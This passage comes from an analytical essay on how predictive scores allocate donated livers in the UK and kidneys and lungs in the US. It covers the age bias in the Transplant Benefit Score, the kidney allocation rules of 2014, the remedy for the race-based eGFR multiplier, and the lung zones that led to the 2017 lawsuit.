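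Someone could also defend the short horizon on moral grounds, which do not depend on the length of the available follow-up. A lifetime horizon would give the young a very large advantage, and a person who thinks that the next five years matter equally to a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old might reject it for that reason. The working group's two aims also conflict here, because a short horizon helps to prevent deaths on the waiting list, while maximising survival from registration requires counting all the years.

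### The simulation before launch and the first results

Allen and colleagues used past data to compare three rules for ranking patients. They built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would have received each liver under each rule, using registrations they had not used to build the models. The rules ranked patients by need alone, by expected survival after the transplant alone, or by the difference between the two models' forecasts. They judged the results by deaths on the waiting list and by patient life-years, and compared them with what the registry recorded under the old system.

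In the simulation, the benefit rule performed best, with fewer deaths than the old system and the most life-years. NHS Blood and Transplant accordingly told the transplant community, in *National Liver Offering Scheme*, to expect more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the list. But nobody knows how long a patient would have lived with a liver that went to someone else, so any such simulation must estimate this with a model, and errors in the model can go unnoticed.

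Early results matched the forecast. Allen and colleagues found that in the first two years, mortality on the waiting list was significantly lower and survival from the time of listing was significantly better, with no harm to survival after transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant used the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) to offer 68% of livers from donors after brain death to adults and larger children.

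Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saved more lives than the one it replaced, but they doubt that counting benefit was the reason. Most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so this half of the calculation barely distinguishes between them. They suspect that deaths fell because the new score measured need better, or because national sharing let livers reach very sick patients in regions that had been short of them. Both changes came in on the same day, so comparing deaths before and after cannot separate their effects. The simulation compared ranking by need with ranking by benefit more cleanly, and they think its results already contained clear signs that survival after the transplant was adding little.

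### Cancer patients and the revisions of 2022 and 2023

The first version of the score made a mistake about liver cancer that is hard to defend. TBS uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, and adding cancer to a patient's data while changing nothing else raised the forecast of survival without a transplant. A longer forecast lowers the score, and Narayanan and colleagues report that cancer patients rarely received livers through TBS in its first three years. The first US exception scores, by contrast, gave cancer patients too much priority.

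In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued that patients and clinicians should be able to understand the basis for such decisions. But ordinary transparency might not have exposed this error, because each model looked reasonable by itself and the absurd result appeared only when somebody ran the same patient through both. Narayanan and colleagues think the two sets of records probably described different populations, with the cancer patients younger or healthier in other ways. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a benefit score that avoids the problem by using one model for all patients.

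A reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises a reply in *The Lancet* in which Raj and colleagues defended the score. They pointed out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that they do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. These are reasons to give some cancer patients less priority, but they do not explain why a tumour should lengthen the life of an otherwise identical patient.

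On October 4, 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the score's baseline survival curves and the weight given to each factor, but kept the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues say the revision corrected the bias against cancer patients.

In a second correction, on May 23, 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, after discussion in two of its committees. The factor had been statistically significant in those models. Whatever the committees' reasons were, there is a good case for not using this factor to allocate livers, even if it improves forecasts. Admission is partly a hospital's decision and depends on its habits and free beds. Counting it also gives hospitals a reason to admit patients just to raise their priority, as the early US rules did.

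### The dispute over younger patients

A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It wrote that the limit understated what young adults stood to gain, and that "Younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives". It added that children had priority for small livers, while young adults would have to compete with all other adults.

The objection reached the public in 2023. TechInformed relays a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. In November the *Financial Times* published an investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who had learned of the score by accident. According to Narayanan and colleagues, Meredith asked the health service for an explanation and was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. Her doctors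 knew little about the score and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. She learned how it treated people her age from an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that, over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through TBS and another 285 through other routes. The 133 transplants disprove Trivedi's claim, but whether younger patients had a fair chance depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were.

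Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, tackled that question by comparing people who were equally ill. They took blood results and ages from 1,808 patients whom the Scottish transplant unit had assessed over 21 years and who were sick enough to join the list. They filled in the other factors with representative synthetic data and calculated what TBS would predict. These are the medians:

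| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| MELD 3.0 | 18 | 18 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| TBS | 706 | 1,317 |

The groups had the same severity by UKELD, MELD and MELD 3.0, yet the older group's median TBS was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Nearly all of the gap in TBS comes from forecast survival without a transplant, which differs between the groups by 598 days, compared with 26 days for forecast survival after a transplant.

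The two complaints need different remedies. The first is that the score counts only five years of benefit. The older group leads by 611 days, or about 20 months, so a younger patient would have the larger lifetime benefit if their gain after the fifth year exceeded an older patient's by more than that. Such a difference seems likely for most pairs of a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old. In those cases, the cap causes the younger patient's disadvantage, and better data on the first five years would not remove it.

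The other complaint is that the score may wrongly predict how long patients will survive on the waiting list. Di Napoli and colleagues found in US data that older people with liver disease die sooner than their blood results suggest, so some difference by age is justified. Attia and colleagues themselves note that mortality became equal across the age range after TBS was introduced, which suggests that older patients had previously been at a disadvantage. But they also suspect bias in the waiting-list records. If centres used to transplant their sickest young patients quickly, few of them would have died waiting, and a model fitted to those records would underestimate young patients' risk of dying without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues describe a similar error in a pneumonia model, which rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care.

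The US score, MELD 3.0, leaves age out, whereas the UK score, TBS, includes it and ranks the older of two equally ill patients higher. TBS may well measure urgency more accurately than MELD 3.0. But NHS Blood and Transplant presented it as a measure of benefit, and people reasonably expect a benefit score to favour patients with more life to gain.

Narayanan and colleagues go further and argue that predictive scores bring in utilitarian ethics, the pursuit of the greatest total good, without a democratic decision. They cite Trivedi's report of a feeling among patients that people born with liver disease have a stronger claim than people who drank. They are right about the lack of public debate, but their argument doesn't fit this case well. Someone who wanted to maximise life-years would object to the cap as strongly as the young patients do, since it leaves out most of the years at stake.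 The cap seems to have been a statistical convenience that nobody checked against any moral theory.

They suggest three remedies for the age gap: collecting more and better data, adjusting the formula so that the ages of recipients match what society thinks is fair, or removing age from the formula. They favour removing age the least, though they admit it would be the easiest to defend to the public. Removing it would also discard a real predictor of death, and older patients would again die more often while waiting. Adjusting the formula seems the most honest option, because somebody would have to state how much priority the young should have and take responsibility for that figure.

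Replies to these criticisms have relied mostly on total deaths. In a 2023 account on agediscrimination.info, NHS Blood and Transplant explained that the system involves tough choices and tries to save as many lives as possible. Allen and colleagues conclude that the scheme met its objectives, and say that monitoring will be used to investigate signs that it disadvantages particular patients. Narayanan and colleagues say that Allen and colleagues' paper lists the five-year cap among its limitations but doesn't mention the effect on the young. A fall in total deaths is important evidence for the scheme, but a rule can reduce deaths overall and still distribute the remaining ones unfairly.

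### Outcomes over ninety months

The ninety-month review covers a much longer period than the early results. It compares adults who registered under the new scheme with those who registered in the years before it, and excludes super-urgent patients. One year after registration, their outcomes were as follows:

| Year of registration | Transplanted | Died or removed because they deteriorated | Still on the list |
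|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |
| March to September 2024 | 62% | 8% | 24% |

The share of patients who died or deteriorated too far for a transplant ranged from 6% to 12%, compared with 10% to 11% before. The share was highest in the year beginning March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted transplantation and suspended TBS offers for more than three months. In later years it settled at 8% or 9%. This improvement is modest but impressive given that fewer patients were getting transplants, and it is what one would expect from a score that directs livers to the people most likely to die soon.

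Over two years the improvement is smaller. Among patients who registered from March 2021 to September 2023, between 11% and 13% died or were removed from the list because their condition deteriorated, compared with 12% to 14% under the old system. The scheme may therefore have only delayed some of the deaths it appeared to prevent in the first year, as more people stayed on the list for longer.

One-year survival after transplant did not change significantly for livers from either kind of donor. This is reassuring because the scheme gave more livers to people in urgent need without an obvious rise in failed operations. But it is not evidence that selecting recipients by TBS leads to longer survival. One year of follow-up could hardly show that, since the score counts survival over five years.

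### The 2025 review and what may replace the score

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme, and in March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients and their families to contribute. A group of charities responded in April with a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for NHS Blood and Transplant to share it openly. There is also confusion about the number of factors in the score, as the current policy lists 22 while *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 28.

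The draft recommendations of September 2025 would have changed the principle behind the ranking. *NLOS*, the response from the charity PSC Support, describes a simpler score that measures need and adds quality of life and other clinical factors to UKELD. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. Patients with cancer and variant syndromes would join a single system with standard exception points, which would end the separate draw for variant syndromes. Patients would also be able to calculate their own score and appeal.

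PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in young adults. It welcomed most of this but asked NHS Blood and Transplant to let centres keep choosing who receives livers from donors after circulatory death until there was evidence that the new system worked. Doctors had used that freedom to help patients who fared badly under TBS. Such decisions may account for some of the 285 younger people who received livers outside TBS, but they also make a patient's chances depend on the judgement of a particular centre.

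Moving from benefit to need is a smaller change than it sounds, because the capped score already measured mostly need. The change also doesn't settle how to treat age. If older patients die sooner than younger patients with the same UKELD, an accurate measure of need will still rank them higher, and adjusting for age means deciding how far to depart from that measure. Quality of life is also hard to account for, since the review found few validated ways to measure it for these patients.

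In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored both the *Lancet* letter and the study of age. PSC Support had complained that some changes agreed earlier had still not been implemented after more than five years.

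## Combining waiting time, matching and expected survival in US kidney allocation

Dialysis can keep people alive for years after their kidneys fail, whereas no machine can replace a failed liver for long. The case for giving kidneys first to the patients closest to death is therefore weaker, and the OPTN's kidney committee decided against doing so. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) explains that deaths on dialysis may result from heart disease or diabetes rather than from the lack of a transplant. Ranking by risk of death would also make people who could benefit greatly from an early transplant wait on dialysis until they were sick enough to qualify. The Final Rule permits allocation that doesn't put the most urgent patients first where life-sustaining technology gives patients an alternative.

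Waiting time gradually became the main criterion for allocating kidneys as others lost importance. Close tissue matches counted most at first, because transplants needed them to last. Better anti-rejection drugs made matching less important, and the OPTN removed points for it in 1995 and again in 2003. The OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) accepted that people may see a queue as fair, but objected that it neither reduces deaths nor improves survival. Kidneys that could last for decades were going to people with few years to live, while some young recipients had to rejoin the list because their kidneys soon failed.

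### The plan to rank by life-years gained

In 2004 the OPTN's board asked for a study of net survival benefit. The result, which the committee published for comment in 2008, was life years from transplant, or LYFT:

LYFT = expected survival with this kidney − expected survival on dialysis

Both figures are medians, the time by which half of similar patients would have died. The OPTN's example is a 55-year-old with diabetes who can expect 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 without one, a gain of 3.6 years. The full calculation also counted each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life on it. If the new kidney worked for all 7.6 years, the 4.0 years on dialysis would count as 3.2, and the gain would be 4.4 years.

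LYFT resembled the UK's Transplant Benefit Score but had no five-year limit. The committee tried horizons of 10 to 30 years and found that short ones favoured the most urgent candidates, as with livers. It rejected any cutoff because kidney recipients live relatively long. Having no cutoff avoided the UK score's problem with younger patients but required forecasting much further ahead.

The committee did not want LYFT to decide alone, since candidates with low scores might lose hope or even stop dialysis. Its proposed score added years on dialysis and points for cPRA (calculated panel reactive antibody), the percentage of donors a patient's antibodies rule out:

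Score = 0.8 × (1 − DPI) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × DPI) × years on dialysis + 4 × cPRA ÷ 100

The donor profile index (DPI) ran from 0 for the best kidneys to 1 for the worst. Apart from an adjustment for antibodies, a candidate's score for the best kidney would depend 80% on life years from transplant (LYFT) and 20% on dialysis time, while the score for the worst kidney would depend entirely on dialysis time. The committee kept the 20% weight on dialysis time for the best kidneys because candidates who could count on a quick offer might not look for a living donor. Living donations to children had fallen after an earlier rule gave children priority for kidneys from young donors.

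Commenters found LYFT too complicated. It used 17 facts about the candidate and donor, and a candidate's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals feared they could not keep everyone's medical tests up to date. Freeman, Matas and colleagues gave the American Society of Transplant Surgeons' view in *Moving kidney allocation forward*. They saw some advantages in the plan but no clear agreement on what role LYFT should have.

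### Matching by age

People at a public forum in 2009 asked for something simpler, and the committee turned to age. Its February 2011 concept paper proposed offering 80% of kidneys first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Update*. A kidney from a 60-year-old would have been offered first to people aged 45 to 75. Expected survival would have guided the allocation of the other 20% of kidneys. Age is easy to check, but the age rule would have treated a healthy 60-year-old and one with severe diabetes alike.

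In August 2011 the committee heard that the plan might breach the Age Discrimination Act because it used age as an arbitrary dividing line. Friedewald, the committee's chair, attributed the objection to the Department of Justice in KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients* and said the plan "could constitute age discrimination and be illegal, so we dropped it".

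The committee then proposed longevity matching, which reserves the best fifth of kidneys for the fifth of candidates likely to live longest after a transplant. Age is still one of the four predictors. Eidelson (2013), in the *Yale Law Journal*, discusses critics who called this age discrimination too, since it deliberately sends good kidneys to younger people. Unlike the 15-year band, which excludes people by age however healthy they are, the forecast lets other evidence outweigh age, but this matters little to an older candidate whose age keeps them out of the favoured group.

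The committee ran more than 50 simulations during these years. UNOS (2012) compared the forecasts for five of the plans:

| Plan | Gain in life-years | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

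By choosing longevity matching, the OPTN gave up about two-thirds of LYFT's forecast gain and kept half of all kidneys for people over 50. The totals are uncertain. In 2008 the committee forecast only a little over 3,000 extra life-years in the first year of its blended score, so the ranking of the plans is probably more reliable than the predicted size of each gain.

### How the 2014 rule works

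The new rule took effect in December 2014. It grades kidneys with the kidney donor profile index (KDPI), which originally combined ten facts about the donor, such as age, height, creatinine and cause of death. Statisticians estimated the effect of each from nearly 70,000 transplants between 1995 and 2005. A KDPI of 90% means the kidney has a higher predicted risk of failure than kidneys from 90% of recent donors, so a lower figure is better.

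A second score, estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS), grades adult candidates by age, years on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. Low scores are better here too. For somebody over 25 who is on dialysis and has never had a transplant, the formula reduces to one of these:

Without diabetes: 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

With diabetes: 1.262 + 0.032 × (age − 25) + 0.216 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

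The OPTN converts each candidate's Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) score to a percentage. Candidates with an EPTS of 20% or less get priority for kidneys with a Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) of 20% or less, and EPTS has no effect on who gets other kidneys. Children have priority for kidneys with a KDPI below 35%. Hospitals often refuse kidneys with a KDPI above 85%, so the OPTN offers these over a wider area from the start to find a recipient quickly.

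Within each class, candidates get one point for each year they have waited, up to two for a close tissue match, four if they have donated an organ, and more points for having antibodies.

Suppose two candidates, E and F, live near the donor. E is 35, has no diabetes and has been on dialysis for two years. F is 62, has diabetes and has been on dialysis for six years. Their tissue matches the donor's equally well, and neither has antibodies or a previous transplant.

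| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.470 | 1.184 |
| Dialysis | 0.346 | 0.420 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1.262 |
| EPTS before conversion | 0.816 | 2.866 |
| Points for waiting time | 2 | 6 |

If E is in the best fifth of candidates and F is not, E ranks first for a kidney with a KDPI of 10%, although F has waited three times as long. For a kidney with a KDPI of 50%, F ranks first by six points to two. The 2008 plan would have ranked them differently for this second kidney. If E stood to gain 12 years from a transplant and F 3.6, their scores would have been:

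| Donor index | E under the 2008 plan | F under the 2008 plan | First under the 2008 plan | First under the 2014 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.20 | 4.27 | E | E |
| 50% | 6.00 | 5.04 | E | F |
| 90% | 2.80 | 5.81 | F | F |

The 2014 rule also differs in that its EPTS score leaves out how long a candidate would survive on dialysis. It therefore favours people who are expected to live a long time after the transplant, whether or not they gain the most from it.

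EPTS is not very accurate. Its C-statistic is 0.69, against 0.87 for MELD, and a model using all the available data reached only about 0.71. The committee replied that EPTS only sorts candidates into two broad groups, and that people at opposite ends of the scale have very different prospects. This is a fair defence of how EPTS treats E and F, but not of how it treats a candidate at 21%, whom the score can barely distinguish from one at 19% but who ranks much lower for the best kidneys. Time on dialysis also raises EPTS, so a candidate near the line can lose priority for these kidneys while waiting for one.

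The OPTN also changed the definition of waiting time. Waiting time used to start no earlier than registration, but it is now backdated to a patient's first regular dialysis, even if a hospital registered them years later. The committee expected this to help patients from ethnic minorities, who often joined the list long after their kidneys failed. People not yet on dialysis still gain time only after they are registered and their estimated kidney function has fallen to 20 or below.

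### Compensating for antibodies

Pregnancy, blood transfusions and earlier transplants can leave people with antibodies against most donors' tissue. A candidate's cPRA (calculated panel reactive antibody) is the estimated percentage of donors ruled out by these antibodies. In 2010, candidates with a cPRA of 0% received about 17 compatible offers a year, while those at 100% received 0.09, or one every 11 years. The old rule gave four points to everyone at 80% or above. Under that rule, candidates at 80% to 84% received transplants at more than twice the rate of people without antibodies, while those near 100% still had almost no chance of one.

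The committee replaced this step with a scale based on how quickly offers become rarer:

| cPRA | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 0 |
| 20–29% | 0.08 |
| 50–59% | 0.48 |
| 80–84% | 2.46 |
| 90–94% | 6.71 |
| 95% | 10.82 |
| 98% | 24.40 |
| 99% | 50.09 |
| 100% | 202.10 |

A year of waiting earns one point, so a cPRA of 100% is worth as much as 202 years of waiting. Even this does little for a patient with no compatible donor nearby, so the rule also put candidates with a cPRA of 98% or above ahead of almost everyone else, locally at 98%, regionally at 99% and nationally at 100%. If F had a cPRA of 98% and matched the donor, F would be offered the best kidney before E. Here, compensating people who are hard to match takes priority over expected survival.

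The OPTN has since changed parts of the rule. HRSA's *Policies* (2025) shows that the OPTN removed the old local areas and regions from kidney allocation on March 15, 2021, and changed the cPRA calculation in January 2023. The four KDPI classes remain, and the 2014 structure still applies because the OPTN has paused work on a new kidney score.

### What happened after 2014

*Changes in Deceased Donor Kidney Transplantation One Year After KAS Implementation* (Stewart et al., 2016) compared national records from before and after the new Kidney Allocation System (KAS) took effect. Transplants between donors and recipients more than 30 years apart in age fell by 23%. Transplants rose sharply for candidates with a cPRA of 99% or 100% and for people who had spent at least ten years on dialysis, then tapered off, which suggests that the new system was clearing a backlog. More kidneys travelled long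 distances and more were slow to start working, but graft survival at six months did not change significantly.

*New Kidney Allocation System Associated With Increased Rates of Transplants Among Black and Hispanic Patients* (Melanson et al., 2017) analysed monthly transplant rates from June 2013 to September 2016. Under the new system, the gap in monthly rates between white and Black candidates narrowed by 0.29 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. A likely reason is that the system counts waiting time from the start of dialysis. But the study covers only people on the waiting list, and a rule for ranking candidates cannot help patients whose doctors never refer them.

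### The race multiplier in estimated kidney function

Candidates not yet on dialysis start earning waiting time when their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, falls to 20. Most healthy adults under 60 have an eGFR above 90. Doctors usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, and for years some equations multiplied the result for patients whom hospitals recorded as Black. Midpage's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025) summarises a case in which the multiplier was about 1.21.

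Suppose a Black patient's blood test gives an eGFR of 18 without the multiplier. Multiplying by 1.21 raises it to 21.8, above the threshold of 20, so the patient earns no waiting time, while a white patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine does. The Black patient qualifies only when the unadjusted figure falls to 16.5. If it drops by two a year, that happens about 21 months after a white patient with the same results would qualify.

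The multiplier had a statistical basis in the studies behind these equations, where Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other people with the same directly measured kidney function. A creatinine equation without race therefore tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others. A common explanation was that Black people have more muscle. Robinson (2024) reports in *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* that the plaintiffs in later lawsuits call this a false assumption.

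MELD 3.0 gives women extra points for a similar reason, so anyone who accepts those points needs a further argument against the race multiplier. The OPTN's committees argued that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for genetic differences. The multiplier also delayed patients who often reached the kidney list late already, whereas the points for women offset a disadvantage in access to livers. These are good reasons to reject the multiplier for allocation even if it improved average accuracy.

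The OPTN lets hospitals use any race-neutral equation to estimate kidney function, so their choice can still affect who qualifies. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds* describes research by Ku suggesting that the race-free equation using creatinine alone may do the most to narrow the racial gap in waiting time earned before dialysis. A gap remained when the equation also included cystatin C.

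### Restoring lost waiting time

On July 27, 2022, the OPTN banned race terms from the eGFR calculations used for allocation. The ban applied only to new calculations, so it did not restore waiting time to candidates who had already lost it. HRSA's *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available* found little immediate change. Hospitals added 6,605 Black candidates to the list before the ban and 6,629 in the six months after it.

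Poff (2022) set out a remedy for the board in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*. Hospitals would search their lists for Black candidates who would have reached an eGFR of 20 earlier without the race multiplier, then apply to backdate those candidates' waiting time, if necessary to a date before they registered. The committees had first planned to make this voluntary because of the work involved, but many commenters wanted every hospital to take part. The board made it compulsory from January 5, 2023, and gave hospitals a year to complete it.

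A candidate qualifies if the multiplier kept an old test result above 20, for example by raising it from 19 to 22. A test that gave 14 with the multiplier and 11 without it doesn't count, because both figures are below 20. Some committee members wanted to exclude people already on dialysis, arguing that late referral had delayed many of them and affects patients of every race. Others replied that an inflated eGFR can cause late referral. The committees included dialysis patients but required evidence that the multiplier had kept them above 20. They rejected a standard award of time because individual losses varied so much.

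More than 21,000 candidates had gained waiting time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to epocrates' summary of a study by Khazanchi and colleagues. The study compared transplant rates by race and dialysis status before and after the waiting-time order. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes the study as a quasi-experimental analysis of 181,314 candidates. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated With Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* reports an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates.

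Moving one person up a queue moves others down, but ConsultantLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that the study found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for other candidates. Any loss would be hard to detect because it was spread over many people and overall transplant rates rose slightly in the same period.

The remedy depended on old laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital received between one month and 21 years of additional waiting time. Another 104 had no suitable records, and nine had died. Patients who had seen few doctors before their kidneys failed were presumably the least likely to have an old blood test, so the remedy may have missed some of those who had lost the most. It also could not help anyone who never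 reached the waiting list.

Hospitals must still check every newly registered candidate. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposed that they write down how they confirm a candidate's race and search for records, and tell all candidates the result. These requirements took effect on September 10, 2025.

### Race in the donor index

KDPI also contained a race term, which gave kidneys from Black donors a worse grade. The term added 0.179 to the donor's risk score, which raised the predicted risk of failure by about 20%. That was more than diabetes (0.130) or high blood pressure (0.126) added, and the same as 14 extra years of age in a donor between 18 and 50. A worse grade could move a kidney out of the class reserved for candidates like E, and could make hospitals more likely to refuse it.

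On October 31, 2024, the OPTN introduced a version of the index that omits race and hepatitis C (OPTN, 2025). According to the American Kidney Fund, the committee removed race because it lacks biological meaning and is a poor proxy for genetic variation, and removed hepatitis C because new treatments mean that kidneys from donors with the virus now do about as well as others. The second reason reflects a change in the medical facts, so it would justify refitting the index whatever one thinks about including race.

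### Legal challenges

By October 2024, patients had filed at least ten lawsuits against UNOS over the eGFR multiplier, according to a Reuters count that Robinson cites. Dexter Welch, a Black man with kidney failure, sued UNOS and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The hospital had found a 2011 record showing that Welch would have qualified without the multiplier. UNOS restored 2,417 days of waiting time (more than six and a half years), but by then Welch was inactive on the list and could not receive offers.

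The defendants argued that the multiplier was longstanding medical practice and that they did not intend to discriminate. In February 2025 a federal court in Tennessee ruled for UNOS on the claim under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal assistance. It held that the government's payments to UNOS under a contract for services are not assistance. The court let claims of intentional discrimination continue against UNOS under state law and against the hospital under both state and federal law.

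America First Legal, a conservative group that opposes race-conscious remedies, has sued the federal health department for records about race-focused transplant reforms. The Washington Examiner's *HHS faces transparency lawsuit over race-focused organ transplant reforms under Biden* reports the group's view that such initiatives put identity ahead of medical necessity. The order does take race into account, since only Black candidates can recover waiting time. But it is much narrower than a general preference, because the multiplier applied only to Black candidates and each must show from their own test results that it delayed them.

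In a proposed class action, UNOS has argued that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. The policy set a threshold of 20 but did not prescribe a formula. That may matter legally, but the threshold's meaning depended on the formula chosen, and the 2022 ban shows that the OPTN could restrict that choice.

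## Setting weights among several principles in the US lung score

The liver and kidney rules usually rank candidates mainly by one principle and include others through exceptions, classes or a few extra points. The US lung rule combines several principles in one sum, the Composite Allocation Score (CAS), which the OPTN has used to rank lung candidates since March 2023. The original version gave up to 25 points for urgency, 25 for expected survival after the transplant, 15 for being hard to match, 25 for being a child or a past living donor, and 10 for being near the donor. The OPTN's lung committee had to set these weights, and it published much of its reasoning.

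### The Lung Allocation Score and its zones

Before 2005, donated lungs in the US went to the candidates who had waited longest, and nearly 30% of patients died before a transplant, according to *Lung Transplantation in a New Era in the Field of Cystic Fibrosis*. The only allowance for illness was a credit of 90 extra days of waiting, given from 1995 to patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*.

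The Lung Allocation Score (LAS) replaced waiting time in 2005. It combined two forecasts: the days a candidate would live during the next year without a transplant (W), and the days the candidate would live during the first year after one (P). Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung*, explain that the risk of dying on the list had twice the weight of survival afterwards. As a formula:

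LAS = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) ÷ 1,095

The constants 730 and 1,095 only put the score on a scale from 0 to 100. The remaining term, P − 2W, equals (P − W) − W. The LAS therefore took the expected benefit over one year and subtracted survival without a transplant a second time, which ranked urgent candidates higher. A candidate expected to live 200 days without a transplant and 330 with one scored 60, while a candidate expected to live 330 days without one and 350 with one scored 38.

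After the change, waits became shorter, surgeons performed more transplants, and the average recipient had a higher score. But the LAS ranked candidates only within a zone. Until November 2017, the first offers went to candidates in the donor's donation service area, the territory of a single procurement organization. These local candidates filled the first six classes on the match run, ahead of everyone else within 500 nautical miles, according to OPTN (2017). A local candidate with a score of 38 would receive an offer before a candidate with a score of 60 in the next territory.

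The boundaries could exclude people who were just outside them. *The Continuous Distribution Model* (Farr, 2022), a presentation by an OPTN board member, describes two transplant centres on either side of the George Washington Bridge, one in New York and one in New Jersey. They were 24 miles apart but in different service areas, and their patients had very different chances of a transplant.

### The 2017 lawsuit

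In November 2017, Miriam Holman, who was 21, was in intensive care at Columbia's hospital in New York, connected to an artificial lung. She had a rare form of pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) that no drug could treat and that kills quickly without a transplant, according to Glazier's *The Lung Lawsuit* (2018). On November 20 she sued the federal health department. She argued that the service areas broke federal law because a lung could go to a local patient while someone in greater need waited in the adjacent area, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lung Disease Patient Asks Court for Help With Transplant System* (2017).

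The Final Rule's restriction on ranking candidates by where they are listed gave this argument a good basis. HRSA ordered the OPTN to conduct an emergency review of whether the service areas complied. On the night of November 24, the day after Thanksgiving, the OPTN replaced them with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital. Thomas Egan, a lung surgeon at the University of North Carolina, told Newswise (2018) that the change was "long overdue" but that the circle should have been larger. In *UNOS Lung Allocation Policy*, Shepard reports that UNOS's chief executive at the time thought UNOS had acted quickly "to protect the community's ability to shape OPTN policy".

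The lawsuit exposed a boundary that was hard to defend, but the new circle still put candidates inside it ahead of sicker ones just outside. By then the lung rule sorted candidates into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance, and each class had similar cutoffs. In December 2018 the OPTN's board decided to rank candidates for every organ by points instead of classes, an approach it calls continuous distribution. It began with lungs, partly because the LAS already contained formulas for estimating survival with and without a transplant.

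### What the old rule implied

The committee first wanted to know what weights the old rule had used in effect. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) applied discrete choice modelling to records of past match runs. This technique normally uses people's choices to infer how much they value each feature of their options. Here it produced a points formula that came close to the computer's rankings.

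Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing paper for the OPTN's board, report that in the analysis for adult donors, proximity accounted for 81% of the score, the LAS for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%. Farr's presentation gives the same figure for proximity and describes the analysis with the words "This is how we think".

That description goes too far, because the match runs came from a computer following a fixed sort. The analysis could recover the effect of the sort but not the beliefs of the people who wrote it. Sorting by zone gives distance complete priority at the zone's boundary and almost none inside it, and a points formula can imitate this only by putting a very large weight on distance. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone thought proximity was eight times as important as medical priority. The figure was still useful,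 because anyone who wanted to keep the old order now had to explain why distance should count for so much.

### Comparing principles in pairs

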